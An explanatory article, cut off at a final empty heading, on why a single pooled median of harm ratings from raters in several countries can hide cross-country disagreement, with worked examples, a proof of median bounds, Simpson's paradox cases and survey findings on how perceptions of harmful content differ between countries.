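# When One Global Median Hides Disagreement Between Raters from Different Countries

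## How ratings from many countries become one score

Developers of chatbots and image generators check their systems' output by asking people to rate it. Each rater scores items, which can be texts, images, prompts or model responses, for how harmful or helpful they are, usually on a scale of a few points. Because the products have users all over the world, larger projects recruit raters in many countries. They often summarise the results with the pooled median, the middle score when everyone's scores are ranked together. Whether the median is a fair summary depends on why the raters disagree. If they see an item the same way and differ only through slips and hesitation, the median is a good guess at what a careful rater would answer. But if people in one country regularly find harm in a response that people elsewhere find innocent, the median can hide that difference.

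### From one response to a model's score

In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot for a joke about a head of state, and the chatbot gives a mild one. An evaluation team shows the exchange to nine raters, three in each of three countries, and asks, "How harmful is this response?" The raters choose from 1 (not harmful), 2 (slightly harmful), 3 (moderately harmful), 4 (very harmful) and 5 (extremely harmful). Those in country A answer 1, 2 and 2, those in country B answer 2, 2 and 3, and those in country C answer 2, 3 and 4.

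The team now needs one score for the item. The mean is the sum of the ratings divided by nine, which is 2.33. The median is the fifth of the nine ratings in sorted order, which is 2. The majority vote is the option chosen by more than half of the raters, which is also 2, with five votes. Teams that want a yes-or-no label can first set a cut-off. If ratings of 3 and above count as harmful, three of the nine raters call the joke harmful, so the majority label is "not harmful".

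The team repeats this for several hundred responses from the same model and combines the item scores, for example by averaging them or reporting the share of responses whose median reaches 3. It can then compare the model with a second one scored on the same prompts. Some teams skip the item scores and take one median over all ratings of all items. Either way, putting the ratings into one list removes the record of which country each came from, and the team can recover it only if it has kept the original ratings.

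In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on rating projects. They divide such a project into four stages: designing the task, choosing raters and collecting their ratings, checking quality, and improving or finalizing the ratings. Teams pool the ratings in the last stage. Several interviewees believed that some of their items were truly ambiguous, but the next step of their work required a single label for each item. Teams often then treat the majority label as a stand-in for the truth.

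The meaning of a pooled score also depends on what the raters were asked to do. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes trained raters, who apply written guidelines and mark an item safe or unsafe, from crowd raters, who report their own perception on a scale. A trained rater who departs from the guidelines has probably made a mistake, but a crowd rater who disagrees with the others may be supplying the information that the team recruited a varied crowd to get. Mishra and colleagues write that safety teams increasingly use scales because a plain "unsafe" leaves out how severe the harm is.

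### Why the median is attractive

A harm scale is ordinal, meaning that its numbers only put the categories in order. A 4 is worse than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may not be as large as the step from 1 to 2. Syiem and Velloso (2026) point out in *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions* that the labels 1, 2, 7, 16 and 41 would carry the same information as 1 to 5.

The mean depends on the spacing between categories as well as their order. In another invented example, three raters give response P the scores 3, 3 and 3, and response Q the scores 1, 2 and 5. P has the higher mean, 3 against 2.67, so it looks more harmful. If the top category is numbered 10 instead of 5, the order of the categories stays the same, but Q's mean rises to 4.33 and Q looks more harmful. The medians stay at 3 and 2. The psychologist S. S. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, gave the general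 rule that the case at the median keeps its place under any relabelling that preserves order, but the case at the mean does so only if the relabelling stretches or shifts the whole scale evenly. *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022) applies this to systems that generate text, and shows that averaging ratings can reverse a person's true preference between two of them.

Outliers also affect the median less than the mean. If the one rater in country A who chose 1 for the joke had clicked 5 by accident, the mean would have risen from 2.33 to 2.78, while the median would have stayed at 2. This helps with paid online raters, some of whom rush.

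Many researchers use means anyway. Stevens himself allowed a "pragmatic sanction" for the practice because it often leads to useful results, but he warned that the error grows as the steps become more unequal. Syiem and Velloso examined 94 papers from a 2024 conference on human-computer interaction and found that, of the 257 tests that compared several groups or factors on ordinal data, 71 were analyses of variance, which compare means. Researchers still disagree about averages over many related questions. There is much wider agreement that a method that assumes equal steps should not be used on answers to a single question, such as one harm rating.

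*Batch Evaluation Metrics in Information Retrieval* (2022) notes that the median is a coarse measure on a short scale. This is one reason people turn the categories into numbers and average them. The median can also hide a split among the raters.

### Comparisons instead of ratings

Many evaluations use pairwise preferences instead of absolute ratings. A rater sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one, rather than scoring a single response on a scale. This keeps habits such as avoiding the end points of a scale from affecting the result, but it doesn't show whether either response was good. Some projects collect both. *MENLO* (2025), an evaluation of how native-like model responses sound in 47 languages, gathered ratings from 1 to 5 and preferences on the same pairs.

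Modern language model leaderboards mostly rank models using pairwise votes, according to *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (2026). The usual method, the Bradley-Terry model, gives each language model one score and assumes that the difference between two scores equals the logarithm of the odds that the first model beats the second in a vote. The method finds the scores that best fit all the votes, then ranks the language models by score.

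*RSI Arena* (2026) uses a scale borrowed from a public leaderboard. On this scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of the votes between them when their answers do not differ in style. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known leaderboard of this kind, members of the public compare the answers of two models. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) say that giving each model one score makes a strong claim, because the scores fix the odds for every pair of models, including pairs that nobody has compared. They found that Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of decisive votes against the smaller Llama 3 8B, while the two models' results against shared opponents implied 60.3%.

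Giving each model a single score also combines votes from people in different countries. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) analyses Arena data that record the language of each prompt but not who voted. An analyst can therefore compare rankings by language, but language is only a rough guide to country because a vote on a Spanish prompt could come from Spain, Peru or the United States.

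### Why raters disagree

Two people may rate the same response 2 and 4 for different reasons. The simplest is noise, which is disagreement that would not recur. For example, a rater might skip a line, or waver between two options and choose the other one tomorrow. Teams tend to attribute too much disagreement to noise. Harvey and colleagues cite evidence that managers of rating projects often treat low agreement on any item as rater error, and that some refuse to pay the raters, even when the task was at fault.

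Unclear instructions are one such fault. "Harmful" could mean harmful to the user, to the people a joke mocks or to public order, and each rater has to decide alone which is meant. *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* (2026) gives a plainer example. Asked to label the name in "Berlin decided ...", one person marks a place and another marks an organisation, because nobody told them how to label a city name that stands for a government. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) counts unclear guidelines as noise too, but they need a different remedy from random slips. Adding raters dilutes random slips but doesn't make a vague question clearer.

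Raters also differ in scale use, the way they turn a judgment into a number. Two raters may find a response equally bad, yet one gives it a 3 and the other a 5. Mishra and colleagues mention people who use only the ends of a scale and people who cluster all their answers around a few points. Such habits can differ between groups. *Cross-cultural evaluation of taste-sound correspondences in AI-generated music* (2026) checked for them by calculating each participant's average across all 36 ratings and the share of those ratings that were a 1 or a 5. *People Are Not Just Their Countries* (2026) compared respondents in European survey data with an artificial model that always picks the midpoint. How closely a group matches this model depends only on how far the group's answers are from the middle, and this distance differed between socio-demographic groups.

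Raters also need to know the context. Whether a reclaimed slur is hate speech depends on who wrote it, so a rater who does not know who wrote it cannot tell. Raters may need local knowledge too. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026), a paper on multilingual safety training, includes a German test prompt containing "Passdeutsche" ("passport Germans"), a far-right insult for naturalised citizens. A fluent speaker who does not follow German politics could easily take it for a bureaucratic term.

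Finally, raters who understand a response equally well and use the scale the same way may still hold different values. If one rater thinks mocking a head of state is a citizen's right and another thinks it damages something worth protecting, clarification won't bring their scores together.

These causes can mix. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) observes that ambiguous language can produce disagreement that follows group identity, because each group resolves the ambiguity in its own way. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a compact way to think about the mixture. In their basic model,

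observed rating = true value of the item + effect of the item's difficulty + stable tendency of the rater + momentary noise.

Adding raters reduces the effect of momentary noise on the combined score. It reduces the effect of raters' stable tendencies only if they lean in different directions. If most people in one country lean the same way, the score depends on how many of them the team recruited. Adding raters does not reduce the error from an item's difficulty, because difficulty can push everyone towards the same mistake. This assumes that each item has one true value. Chew and colleagues also give a second version, for subjective or value-laden tasks, in which the true value may differ between raters, so a pooled score has no single true value to approach.

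Pooling is misleading only for some kinds of disagreement. If the disagreement is just noise, pooling is appropriate. The clearest case against pooling is when raters hold different values, because the pooled median then reflects whichever view was more common among the people recruited. Differences in knowledge are nearly as bad, because the few raters who recognise an insult may be right but are too few to change the median. Unclear instructions call for a better question before ratings are pooled. Differences in how raters use the scale are a problem when they follow country, because the pooled score can then change with the mix of raters even if nobody's judgment has changed. Telling these causes apart requires repeated ratings and statistical models, so it can't be done from a single pooled score.

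### A pooled median of 5.0

Neuwinger and colleagues built a large collection of harmful and harmless prompts for training and testing chatbots in up to 60 languages. Their software takes harmful English requests, replaces the dangerous words with blanks, translates the rest and fills in the blanks, in some versions with local people, groups or events. To check the result, they asked professionals in AI safety, content moderation and similar fields to rate prompts in a language they spoke natively or fluently. The raters saw the prompts but no model answers.

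In one question, raters judged cultural fit, meaning whether the places, institutions and customs in a prompt made sense in its setting. The scale ran from 1 ("clearly inconsistent with the setting") to 5 ("consistently plausible and appropriate"), and raters could leave the question blank if a prompt had no cultural details. The study received 15 submissions in 11 languages, with 466 ratings of cultural fit. The pooled median was 5.0 and the mean 4.46, and only 6.4% of the ratings were a 1 or a 2.

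| Language | Submissions | Ratings of cultural fit | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulgarian | 2 | 80 | 4.86 |
| English | 2 | 49 | 4.86 |
| Croatian | 1 | 40 | 4.68 |
| German | 2 | 55 | 4.65 |
| Bosnian | 1 | 40 | 4.55 |
| Serbian | 1 | 40 | 4.55 |
| Simplified Chinese | 1 | 9 | 4.44 |
| Ukrainian | 2 | 74 | 4.39 |
| French | 1 | 21 | 3.90 |
| Swiss German | 1 | 18 | 3.72 |
| Greek | 1 | 40 | 3.23 |

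The median correctly describes the list, because at least half of the ratings were a 5, but it supports very few other conclusions. Neuwinger and colleagues warn in their appendix that the pooled figures describe these ratings and do not estimate what any population thinks. Each language had one or two submissions. Bulgarian contributed 80 ratings to the pool and Chinese nine, so the languages carry very unequal weight.

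Reading the Greek mean as the opinion of Greek speakers would be just as wrong. The prompts differed between languages, so this was not a crossed design, in which every group rates the same items. The Greek prompts may have been worse. They also received the lowest mean for natural wording, 3.38, and comments across the study mention literal translations and unfamiliar institutions. But the one Greek respondent may equally have been a strict rater, and a single submission is not enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

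Raters in the same study also judged whether each prompt's label, "harmful" or "benign", was right, and speakers of the same language did not always agree. The two English submissions matched on 39 of 40 prompts, as did the two German ones, but the two Ukrainian submissions matched on only 27. Most disputes concerned prompts labelled benign, where some raters felt that a fictional or softened request was still harmful. Neuwinger and colleagues attribute these disputes partly to different readings of the instructions.

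## What a pooled median discards

One or two raters per language are too few to show whether strict scores reflect the individual rater or the country. The effect of pooling is easier to see with more raters. In a hypothetical example, 100 raters in each of two countries score the same chatbot response from 1 (harmless) to 5 (very harmful).

| Rating | Country A | Country B | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
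| 1 | 60 | 0 | 60 |
| 2 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 3 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | 0 | 60 | 60 |

The median is 1 in country A and 5 in country B. When all 200 ratings are pooled and sorted, the 100th and 101st are both 3, so the pooled median is 3. It would also be 3 if all 200 people had rated the response 3. A developer who concludes from the pooled median that most people find the response moderately harmful would be wrong, since only 20 of the 200 raters chose 3.

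The score also depends on recruitment. Suppose the team had hired 120 raters in A and 80 in B, and opinion within each country had stayed the same. Then 108 of the 200 ratings would be a 1 or a 2, and the pooled median would be 2. With 80 raters from A and 120 from B, it would be 4. In fact the team could get any score on the scale by changing the mix:

| Share of raters from country A | Pooled median |
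|---|---|
| Over 83.3% | 1 |
| 55.6% to 83.3% | 2 |
| 44.4% to 55.6% | 3 |
| 16.7% to 44.4% | 4 |
| Under 16.7% | 5 |

The mean moves much less, from 2.7 with 120 raters from A to 3.3 with 80. A few stray ratings barely affect the median, but when most ratings are at the two ends of the scale, a modest change in the mix of raters can move it from one end to the other.

### The limits of a pooled median

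A pooled median always lies between the lowest and highest group medians, and the proof is short.

Let F₁(x) be the share of group 1 whose rating is x or lower, F₂(x) the same share for group 2, and so on. The share for the whole pool is then

F(x) = w₁F₁(x) + w₂F₂(x) + … + wₖFₖ(x),

where the weights w are the groups' shares of the pool and add up to 1. *Loss Data Analytics* (2018), an actuarial textbook, has the same formula for any population that consists of sub-groups. Take the median to be the lowest score at which F reaches one half. At any score below the lowest group median, every group's share is under one half, so their weighted average is too, and the pooled median must be higher. At the highest group median, every group's share is at least one half, so the average is as well, and the pooled median can't be higher than that. The result also holds under the usual convention of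 averaging the two middle ratings in an even-sized pool.

The pooled median must lie between the lowest and highest country medians. If every country's median is 3, the pooled median is 3 whatever the mix. If the country medians are 1 and 5, the bounds allow every score on the scale. Some other summaries can fall outside the range of the group values. Nathan Keyfitz, in his foreword to a reprint of Haunsperger and Saari's *The Lack of Consistency for Statistical Decision Procedures* (1991), describes colleagues who calculated a life expectancy for the whole Soviet Union and found it lower than that of any single republic.

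Within the bounds, a large minority may have no influence on the pooled median. In another invented example, 60% of the raters come from one country and all choose 1, while the other 40% come from a second country. If the second country's raters all change their answer from 1 to 5, the mean rises from 1 to 2.6, but the pooled median stays at 1.

Laslier (2018), in *The strange “Majority Judgment”*, makes a related objection to electing the candidate with the best median grade. He argues that this means finding the half of the population that is easiest to satisfy and neglecting the other half. For harm ratings, this criticism is fairest when the majority agrees among itself. If the majority is divided, the minority can move the median, but only within limits that the majority's ratings set. A country with 40% of the raters can move it anywhere from one-sixth to five-sixths of the way up everyone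 else's ranked ratings. A country with 10% can move it only between about the 44th and 56th percentiles, which are often the same score on a five-point scale.

### When the safer model gets the worse score

Pooling can also put two models in the wrong order. In this invented example, 100 people rate each model, but the mix of countries differs between the two groups of raters, and raters from the same country all give a particular model the same rating.

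| | Country A | Country B | Pooled median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 20 raters, all choose 1 | 80 raters, all choose 3 | 3 |
| Model Y | 80 raters, all choose 2 | 20 raters, all choose 4 | 2 |

Raters in both countries find model X less harmful than model Y, yet X has the worse pooled median. This happens because raters in country B score both models more harshly, and most of X's raters come from B. X also has the worse pooled mean, at 2.6 compared with 2.4 for Y.

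This is a case of Simpson's paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines as an association that appears, disappears or reverses when a population is divided into subpopulations. Most textbook cases involve rates, but it happens with medians too. *The most misleading statistics of all, thanks to Simpson's Paradox* (Hern, 2013) retells an example from the New York Times. The median American wage, after inflation, rose by 0.9% between 2000 and 2013, but it fell by 7.9% for high-school dropouts, 4.7% for high-school graduates, 7.6% for people with some college education and 1.2% for people with a degree. The overall median rose because the workforce had come to include many more college graduates, who earn more. In the same way, if a company moves its rating work to more lenient countries between two versions of a chatbot, its harm score could improve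 even though raters in every country think the chatbot has become worse.

Giving both models the same mix of raters prevents the reversal in the table. With 20 raters from A and 80 from B for each model, the medians are 3 for X and 4 for Y. With 80 from A and 20 from B, they are 1 and 2. In both countries, the share of raters at or below each score is at least as large for X as for Y. If the weights are the same for both models, the formula for F implies that this is also true of the pool, so X's median can't be higher than Y's. Haunsperger and Saari similarly prove that, for success rates in medical trials, using the same ratio of treated to untreated patients in each place is necessary and sufficient to rule out a reversal. A crossed design automatically gives both models the same mix of raters.

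However, the argument holds only if X does at least as well at every score, which a lower median in each country doesn't guarantee. In Laslier's example, 11 friends choose between two restaurants by median grade. Among the nine who arrive on time, restaurant A has a median of "quite good" and B only "acceptable". The two latecomers also prefer A, which they grade "excellent" against "very good" for B. But when all 11 friends' grades are combined, B's median rises to "good", A's stays at "quite good", and B wins. Everyone graded both restaurants, so unequal mixes of raters can't be the cause. Haunsperger and Saari found the same problem in the Kruskal-Wallis test, a common method that replaces measurements with ranks. In their example, machine 1 ranks first of three in each of two data sets, but machine 3 ranks first when the data are combined.

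It is unclear how often reversals happen in rating projects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites simulations in which fewer than 3% of randomly generated tables showed a reversal, which suggests they are rare, but recruitment isn't random. A team that rates one model in March and another in September, using whichever raters are available, is at much greater risk of a reversal than one that uses the same people for both.

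### Other ways to get one number

One alternative to the pooled median is the mean. Another is the median of country medians, which gives each country equal weight however many raters it has. A third is to weight the ratings so that each country counts in proportion to its population. The table applies all three to the invented examples above. The last row assumes that country A has 90% of the two countries' combined population.

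| Summary | 100 from A, 100 from B | 120 from A, 80 from B | 80 from A, 120 from B | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled median | 3 | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Pooled mean | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 2.6 | 2.4 |
| Median of country medians | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Population-weighted median | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The mean uses every rating, so it always changes when a minority moves from 1 to 5. But it still depends on who was recruited, still ranks X and Y wrongly, and treats the steps of the scale as equal.

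The median of country medians does not depend on the number of raters per country, and it ranks X and Y correctly, because a model with the lower median in every country also has the lower median of those medians. However, three raters in one country count as much as 300 in another, so one careless rater can determine a country's median. The median of country medians can also differ from the score most raters chose. Suppose five countries have 100 raters each. In three of them, 51 people choose 5 and 49 choose 1, and in the other two everybody chooses 1. The median of the country medians is 5, though only 153 of the 500 raters chose it. With just two countries, as in the table, the median is the midpoint between 1 and 5, which again assumes equal steps.

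Population weights come from survey research. As CESSDA's *Weights of survey data* explains, international surveys often interview similar numbers of people in countries of very different sizes, so they need weights to describe the combined population. The European Social Survey recommends a weight that also corrects for unequal chances of selection and for differences between the sample and the population within each country. Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, apply the idea to raters. Each rating gets the weight

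group's share of the population ÷ group's share of the raters.

If A and B have equal populations but the team hired 120 raters in A and 80 in B, each rating from A gets a weight of 0.5 ÷ 0.6 = 0.83 and each rating from B gets 0.5 ÷ 0.4 = 1.25. The weighted median is then 3, as it was with 100 raters from each.

Eckman and colleagues tested their method on simulated ratings of 3,000 tweets. They assumed two equally common types of people, one more likely than the other to find a tweet offensive, and gave the less sensitive type two-thirds or more of the ratings. Classifiers trained on these unbalanced ratings were worse at predicting what share of people would call a tweet offensive. When the more sensitive type supplied a third of the ratings, counting its ratings twice largely fixed this. Neither the imbalance nor the correction changed accuracy on yes-or-no labels much, so a team that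 checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. For hate speech, which was rarer, the correction helped only on tweets that had divided the original raters. The simulated ratings were also easier to correct than real ones, because the researchers knew exactly which types of people existed and how common they were.

Weighting determines whose opinion the number represents, but it doesn't show disagreement. With 90% of the population in A, the first response in the table gets a 1 even though most people in B gave it a 5. A response that everyone in both countries finds harmless gets the same score.

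### Majority votes lose the same information

Many safety datasets use yes-or-no labels, and a majority vote on such labels is also a median. If "harmless" is coded as 0 and "harmful" as 1, the median of an odd number of labels is 1 exactly when more than half of them are 1. A vote of 51 to 50 therefore gives the same label as a vote of 101 to 0.

The same is true of three ordered labels and three raters whenever two of the raters agree, because the label they share must be the median. For example, in *HateXplain*, a widely used dataset for training hate speech detectors, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) had three paid online workers label each of 20,148 social media posts as normal, offensive or hate speech, and kept the majority label. All three workers chose different labels for 919 posts, which Mathew and colleagues left out of their analysis. The median label for each of these posts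 would have been "offensive", which two of the three workers had not chosen.

In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) examined the individual labels and found that raters disagreed on 48.7% of the 15,383 training posts. The test set had 950 split votes. In 405 of them (42.6%), the raters chose only between "offensive" and "hate speech", which Muhumuza and colleagues take as a sign that people draw the line between offence and hate in different places. That is plausible, but in the other 545 at least one rater called the post normal, so disputes over whether a post was harmful at all were more common. They also report more disagreement on posts with the majority label "offensive" (67.9%) than on hate speech (50.5%) or normal posts (35.5%). Some of this difference is expected because "offensive" is the middle category, so raters can depart from it in two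 directions.

They then trained three classifiers based on BERT, a language model from 2018, and compared their predictions with the majority labels.

| What the classifier learned from | Accuracy on unanimous posts | Accuracy on split votes | Average confidence in wrong answers, offensive/hate disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority label | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.71 |
| Share of raters choosing each label | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.65 |
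| Separate predictions for 106 raters, then averaged | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.50 |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that changes to training can't recover what the majority vote discards, so projects must change how they collect labels. The accuracy figures are weaker evidence for this than they look. On a split vote, a classifier that predicts the minority label is counted as wrong, and even a rater picked at random from the three who labelled the post would match the majority only two times in three. The confidence figures are more worrying, because the classifier trained only on majority labels was much more confident in its wrong answers, which gives a moderator little warning that people had disagreed about the post.

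Three raters per post are too few to show why they disagreed. A two-to-one split could reflect different values or one person's slip, and the dataset has no information on the raters' backgrounds that could link the splits to country or culture. Muhumuza and colleagues offer some evidence against carelessness. Raters had highlighted the words behind their decisions, and when the dispute was between "offensive" and "hate", pairs who chose different labels had highlighted much the same words as pairs who agreed. But *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) reports that two researchers reviewed 597 HateXplain posts on which a classifier had contradicted the official label, and found problems with 335 of the labels. Some posts labeled "normal" contained derogatory language about a group. This doesn't give an error rate for the whole dataset,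 because the researchers reviewed only posts where the classifier disagreed with the label, but mistakes clearly account for some of the disagreement.

Muhumuza and colleagues propose, among other remedies, replacing the categories with a harm scale from 1 to 5. Such a scale records more detail than three labels do, but if the team then takes a pooled median, it has the same problem as in the example of the two countries at the start of this section.

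### When a pooled median is sound

Pooling is safest when ratings have the same distribution in every country, because the mix of raters then has no systematic effect on the pooled median. If only the medians match, the pooled median is still stable, but it may hide a difference in spread. For example, everyone in one country might choose 3, while raters in another give 40 ones, 20 threes and 40 fives. Both countries have a median of 3, but raters disagree only in the second.

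A pooled median can also be valid when countries disagree, if the team wants the median opinion of a particular population and its raters or weights match that population. A company with 90% of its users in country A could reasonably report a score of 1 as the view of its typical user. But it couldn't use that score to tell regulators in country B that people there find the response harmless.

Comparing models is often easier than scoring single responses if the same raters judge every model, because rater differences on individual items can cancel out over a large test. Jha (2026) found in *Whose Gold?* that experts and crowd workers ranked six models identically even though they picked opposite winners on 9.2% of the items where each group was unanimous. These differences do not cancel out when a team uses the item labels themselves, for instance to train a harm filter.

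## How judgments of harm differ between countries

When researchers show the same content to people in several countries, they find that the countries broadly agree about what is worst, differ modestly in average strictness, and disagree strongly over particular kinds of content. Countries rarely give ratings at opposite ends of a harm scale. People within a country also disagree a great deal, which makes differences between countries harder to measure.

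### Ranking 66 kinds of harmful content

*Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in Brazil, Egypt, India, Indonesia, the Philippines, Turkey, the United States and Vietnam, with 204 to 220 in each country. The survey covered 66 kinds of content that platforms' rules address, from clickbait to images of child exploitation. Each respondent rated a random 33 of them, so each kind received about 100 ratings per country. A short scenario represented each kind. The one for dehumanising hate speech was a Facebook post that called people from a certain country insects.

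Respondents said how much they would fine the person who posted the content, and how much Facebook should spend to remove it ahead of other content. They answered in local currency and could enter any amount, including zero, because Jiang and colleagues wanted to avoid the ceiling of an ordinary rating scale, such as a harm scale from 1 to 5. On a five-point question about how upsetting the content was, Americans gave child exploitation imagery an average of 4.68 and clickbait 2.48, a ratio of less than 2 to 1. When they answered in money, the ratio was almost 15 to 1.

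Open-ended answers need more cleaning, since people can give extreme values such as a fine of 100 quadrillion dollars, which one respondent proposed. Jiang and colleagues capped the top 5% of values and rescaled each person's answers so that the lowest became 0 and the highest 550,000. Rescaling makes different currencies comparable, but it also gives lenient and harsh respondents the same minimum and maximum. The survey can therefore show which content each country takes most seriously, but reveal little about which country is strictest overall.

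For each country, Jiang and colleagues averaged the fines and the removal spending and ranked the 66 kinds of content from 1 (most severe) to 66 (least severe). They also sorted the kinds into nine topics. The table gives the median rank of the kinds in each topic.

| Topic | Whole sample | Brazil | Egypt | India | Indonesia | Philippines | Turkey | US | Vietnam |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
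| Vulnerable groups | 10 | 9 | 18.5 | 13 | 16 | 9 | 9 | 5.5 | 18 |
| Financial harm | 15.5 | 19 | 22 | 16 | 19.5 | 15.5 | 17.5 | 15.5 | 15 |
| Mass-scale harm | 23 | 19 | 15 | 20 | 25 | 18 | 42 | 27 | 23 |
| Self-harm | 28.5 | 31 | 31.5 | 36.5 | 23.5 | 33 | 28.5 | 30 | 40.5 |
| Violence | 31 | 27 | 43 | 43 | 42 | 46 | 41 | 23 | 40 |
| Regulated goods | 31.5 | 46.5 | 48.5 | 31 | 25 | 35.5 | 31.5 | 42 | 23 |
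| Sexual content | 36 | 39.5 | 21.5 | 30.5 | 37.5 | 32 | 37.5 | 32 | 43.5 |
| Other harm to people or property | 43 | 38.5 | 43 | 43 | 39 | 41.5 | 36 | 46.5 | 32 |
| Platform abuse and spam | 60.5 | 59.5 | 61.5 | 57.5 | 56.5 | 57.5 | 61.5 | 59.5 | 56.5 |

Sales of regulated goods, such as marijuana and firearms, rank 23 in Vietnam and 48.5 in Egypt. Mass-scale harm, which includes terrorism and the sale of human organs, ranks 15 in Egypt and 42 in Turkey. A global figure can mislead. Violence, for example, ranks 31 in the whole sample, but six of the eight countries put it between 40 and 46. Only Brazil and the United States give it a rank number below 31.

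A country's median rank for a topic can also hide differences within that topic. Mass-scale harm contains 13 kinds of content, and Turkish respondents ranked seven of them 42nd or lower but placed others near the top. The resulting median of 42 suggests that they were fairly relaxed about the topic as a whole, but in every country, including Turkey, it accounted for more of the six most severe kinds of content than any other topic.

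Countries differ even more over single kinds of content. For 18 of the 66 kinds, the highest and lowest country ranks were at least 33 places apart, half the length of the list. The gap was 45 places for the sexualisation of minors and for depictions of self-injury, and 43 for marijuana sales. These gaps are between the two most extreme of eight countries, so a typical pair is closer. Sampling error also contributes to the gaps. On the curve that Jiang and colleagues fitted to the American answers, each step up the ranking adds only about 3% to severity, so with about 100 ratings per kind, sampling error could easily move a kind by several places. A difference of 40 places is harder to attribute to chance, because on the same curve it would make one kind of content about three times as severe as the other.

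The countries' rankings were still similar overall. The correlation between two countries' rankings, which would be 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.63 for Egypt and Vietnam to 0.89 for India and the Philippines. Half of the 28 pairs had correlations above 0.76. Sampling error usually lowers such correlations, so the underlying agreement is probably somewhat stronger.

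Jiang and colleagues also looked for clusters of similar countries and settled on five: Brazil with the United States, India with the Philippines, Vietnam with Indonesia, and Egypt and Turkey each alone. The clusters are weak, with a silhouette score of only 0.13. This score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how much closer members are to their own cluster than to the nearest other one. The Philippines and the United States correlate at 0.84 despite being in different clusters, which is higher than the 0.81 between Vietnam and Indonesia, which share one. These results give little support for using raters in Indonesia to stand in for raters in Vietnam.

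The survey's wording is another source of doubt. Jiang and colleagues point out that the categories came largely from American platforms and reached most respondents in translation. People elsewhere may have understood them differently, and harms not covered by American rules could not appear. The survey also didn't collect respondents' reasons, and Jiang and colleagues warn against explaining a country's ranking by its supposed culture.

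### Scoring the same comments in 21 countries

Ratings of individual texts are a closer comparison to AI evaluation, in which people score individual outputs. *D3CODE* (2024) is a dataset of offensiveness ratings from 4,309 people in 21 countries, grouped into eight regions. *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024) analysed the same raters. Each participant scored 40 of 4,554 English social media comments on a scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive", and at least three people in every region scored each comment. The design is crossed for regions but not for countries, because three raters cannot cover the four countries of a region such as the Sinosphere (China, Japan, South Korea and Vietnam).

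Average scores differed significantly in 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. The exceptions were Oceania and the Sinosphere, Western Europe and North America, and sub-Saharan Africa and the Indian region (which also includes Singapore). Participants in the Arab region gave the highest average score, 1.19 on a scale that starts at 0, followed by those in Latin America with 1.13. Oceania and the Sinosphere had the lowest averages, both 0.80. The differences between regions remained after Davani and colleagues accounted for age, gender or socio-economic status.

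With so many ratings, even small differences become statistically significant. The gap between the Arab region and Oceania was 0.39 points, but scores within these regions had standard deviations of 1.48 and 1.19, so many people in Oceania gave higher scores than many people in the Arab region.

Davani and colleagues attribute 39.5% of the variation in scores to differences between individuals, 2.9% to countries and 0.7% to regions. Much of the disagreement that a pooled median discards is therefore between people in the same part of the world, and three raters give an unreliable estimate of their region's view of any one comment. The shares for countries and regions describe general strictness, the tendency to score everything higher or lower, so their small size doesn't mean that a team can ignore country. Suppose people in one country score insults to religion high and profanity low, and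 people in another do the reverse. The two countries' average scores could be identical even though their raters disagreed about almost every comment.

Moral values explain some of the differences between individuals. Participants answered a questionnaire about their moral concerns, including "care", which covers avoiding harm to others. People who scored one point higher on care than their country's average gave offensiveness scores 0.14 points higher. A country's average on care had no clear effect. Two people of the same nationality can therefore disagree more about offensiveness than two typical people from different countries.

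Unclear instructions explain at most part of the regional differences. Half of the participants received a definition of extremely offensive language, which mentioned profanity and insults aimed at a person or group, while the other half relied on their own understanding. The regional differences were somewhat smaller among people with the definition, but they remained significant. An evaluation team can reduce disagreement with better guidelines, but this evidence suggests it should still expect some regional differences.

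The regional averages also hide differences between countries. Raters in China gave the lowest average score of any country, below 0.6, which pulled down the average for the Sinosphere. Davani and colleagues suspect that this may reflect this particular group of raters as much as the country, since more than two-thirds of them were between 30 and 50, a much larger share than in most other countries. Their regional results held when they excluded China. However, cultural similarity to the United States had no significant relationship with scores across all 21 countries, but when China was excluded, raters in more similar countries gave significantly lower scores.

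Comparing the two surveys suggests that people in different countries can rank harms similarly but score them more or less strictly. Brazil and the United States had the second most similar rankings in the study by Jiang and colleagues, with a correlation of 0.88. But among the raters studied by Davani and colleagues, Brazilians averaged above 1.2, and people in Latin America scored comments as more offensive than people in North America. The tasks were too different to prove this, but if a team pooled Brazilian and American scores, its median could rise or fall with the mix of raters it recruited, even if both groups ranked the items similarly.

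The choice of participants and comments limits how far these figures apply elsewhere. Participants had to report a high level of English, which excludes most of the population in many countries. Half of the comments were selected for likely disagreement, based on earlier raters' scores, and another 40% mentioned gender, sexual orientation or religion. Most ordinary chatbot answers offend nobody, so raters would probably agree more on them.

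### When national majorities differ

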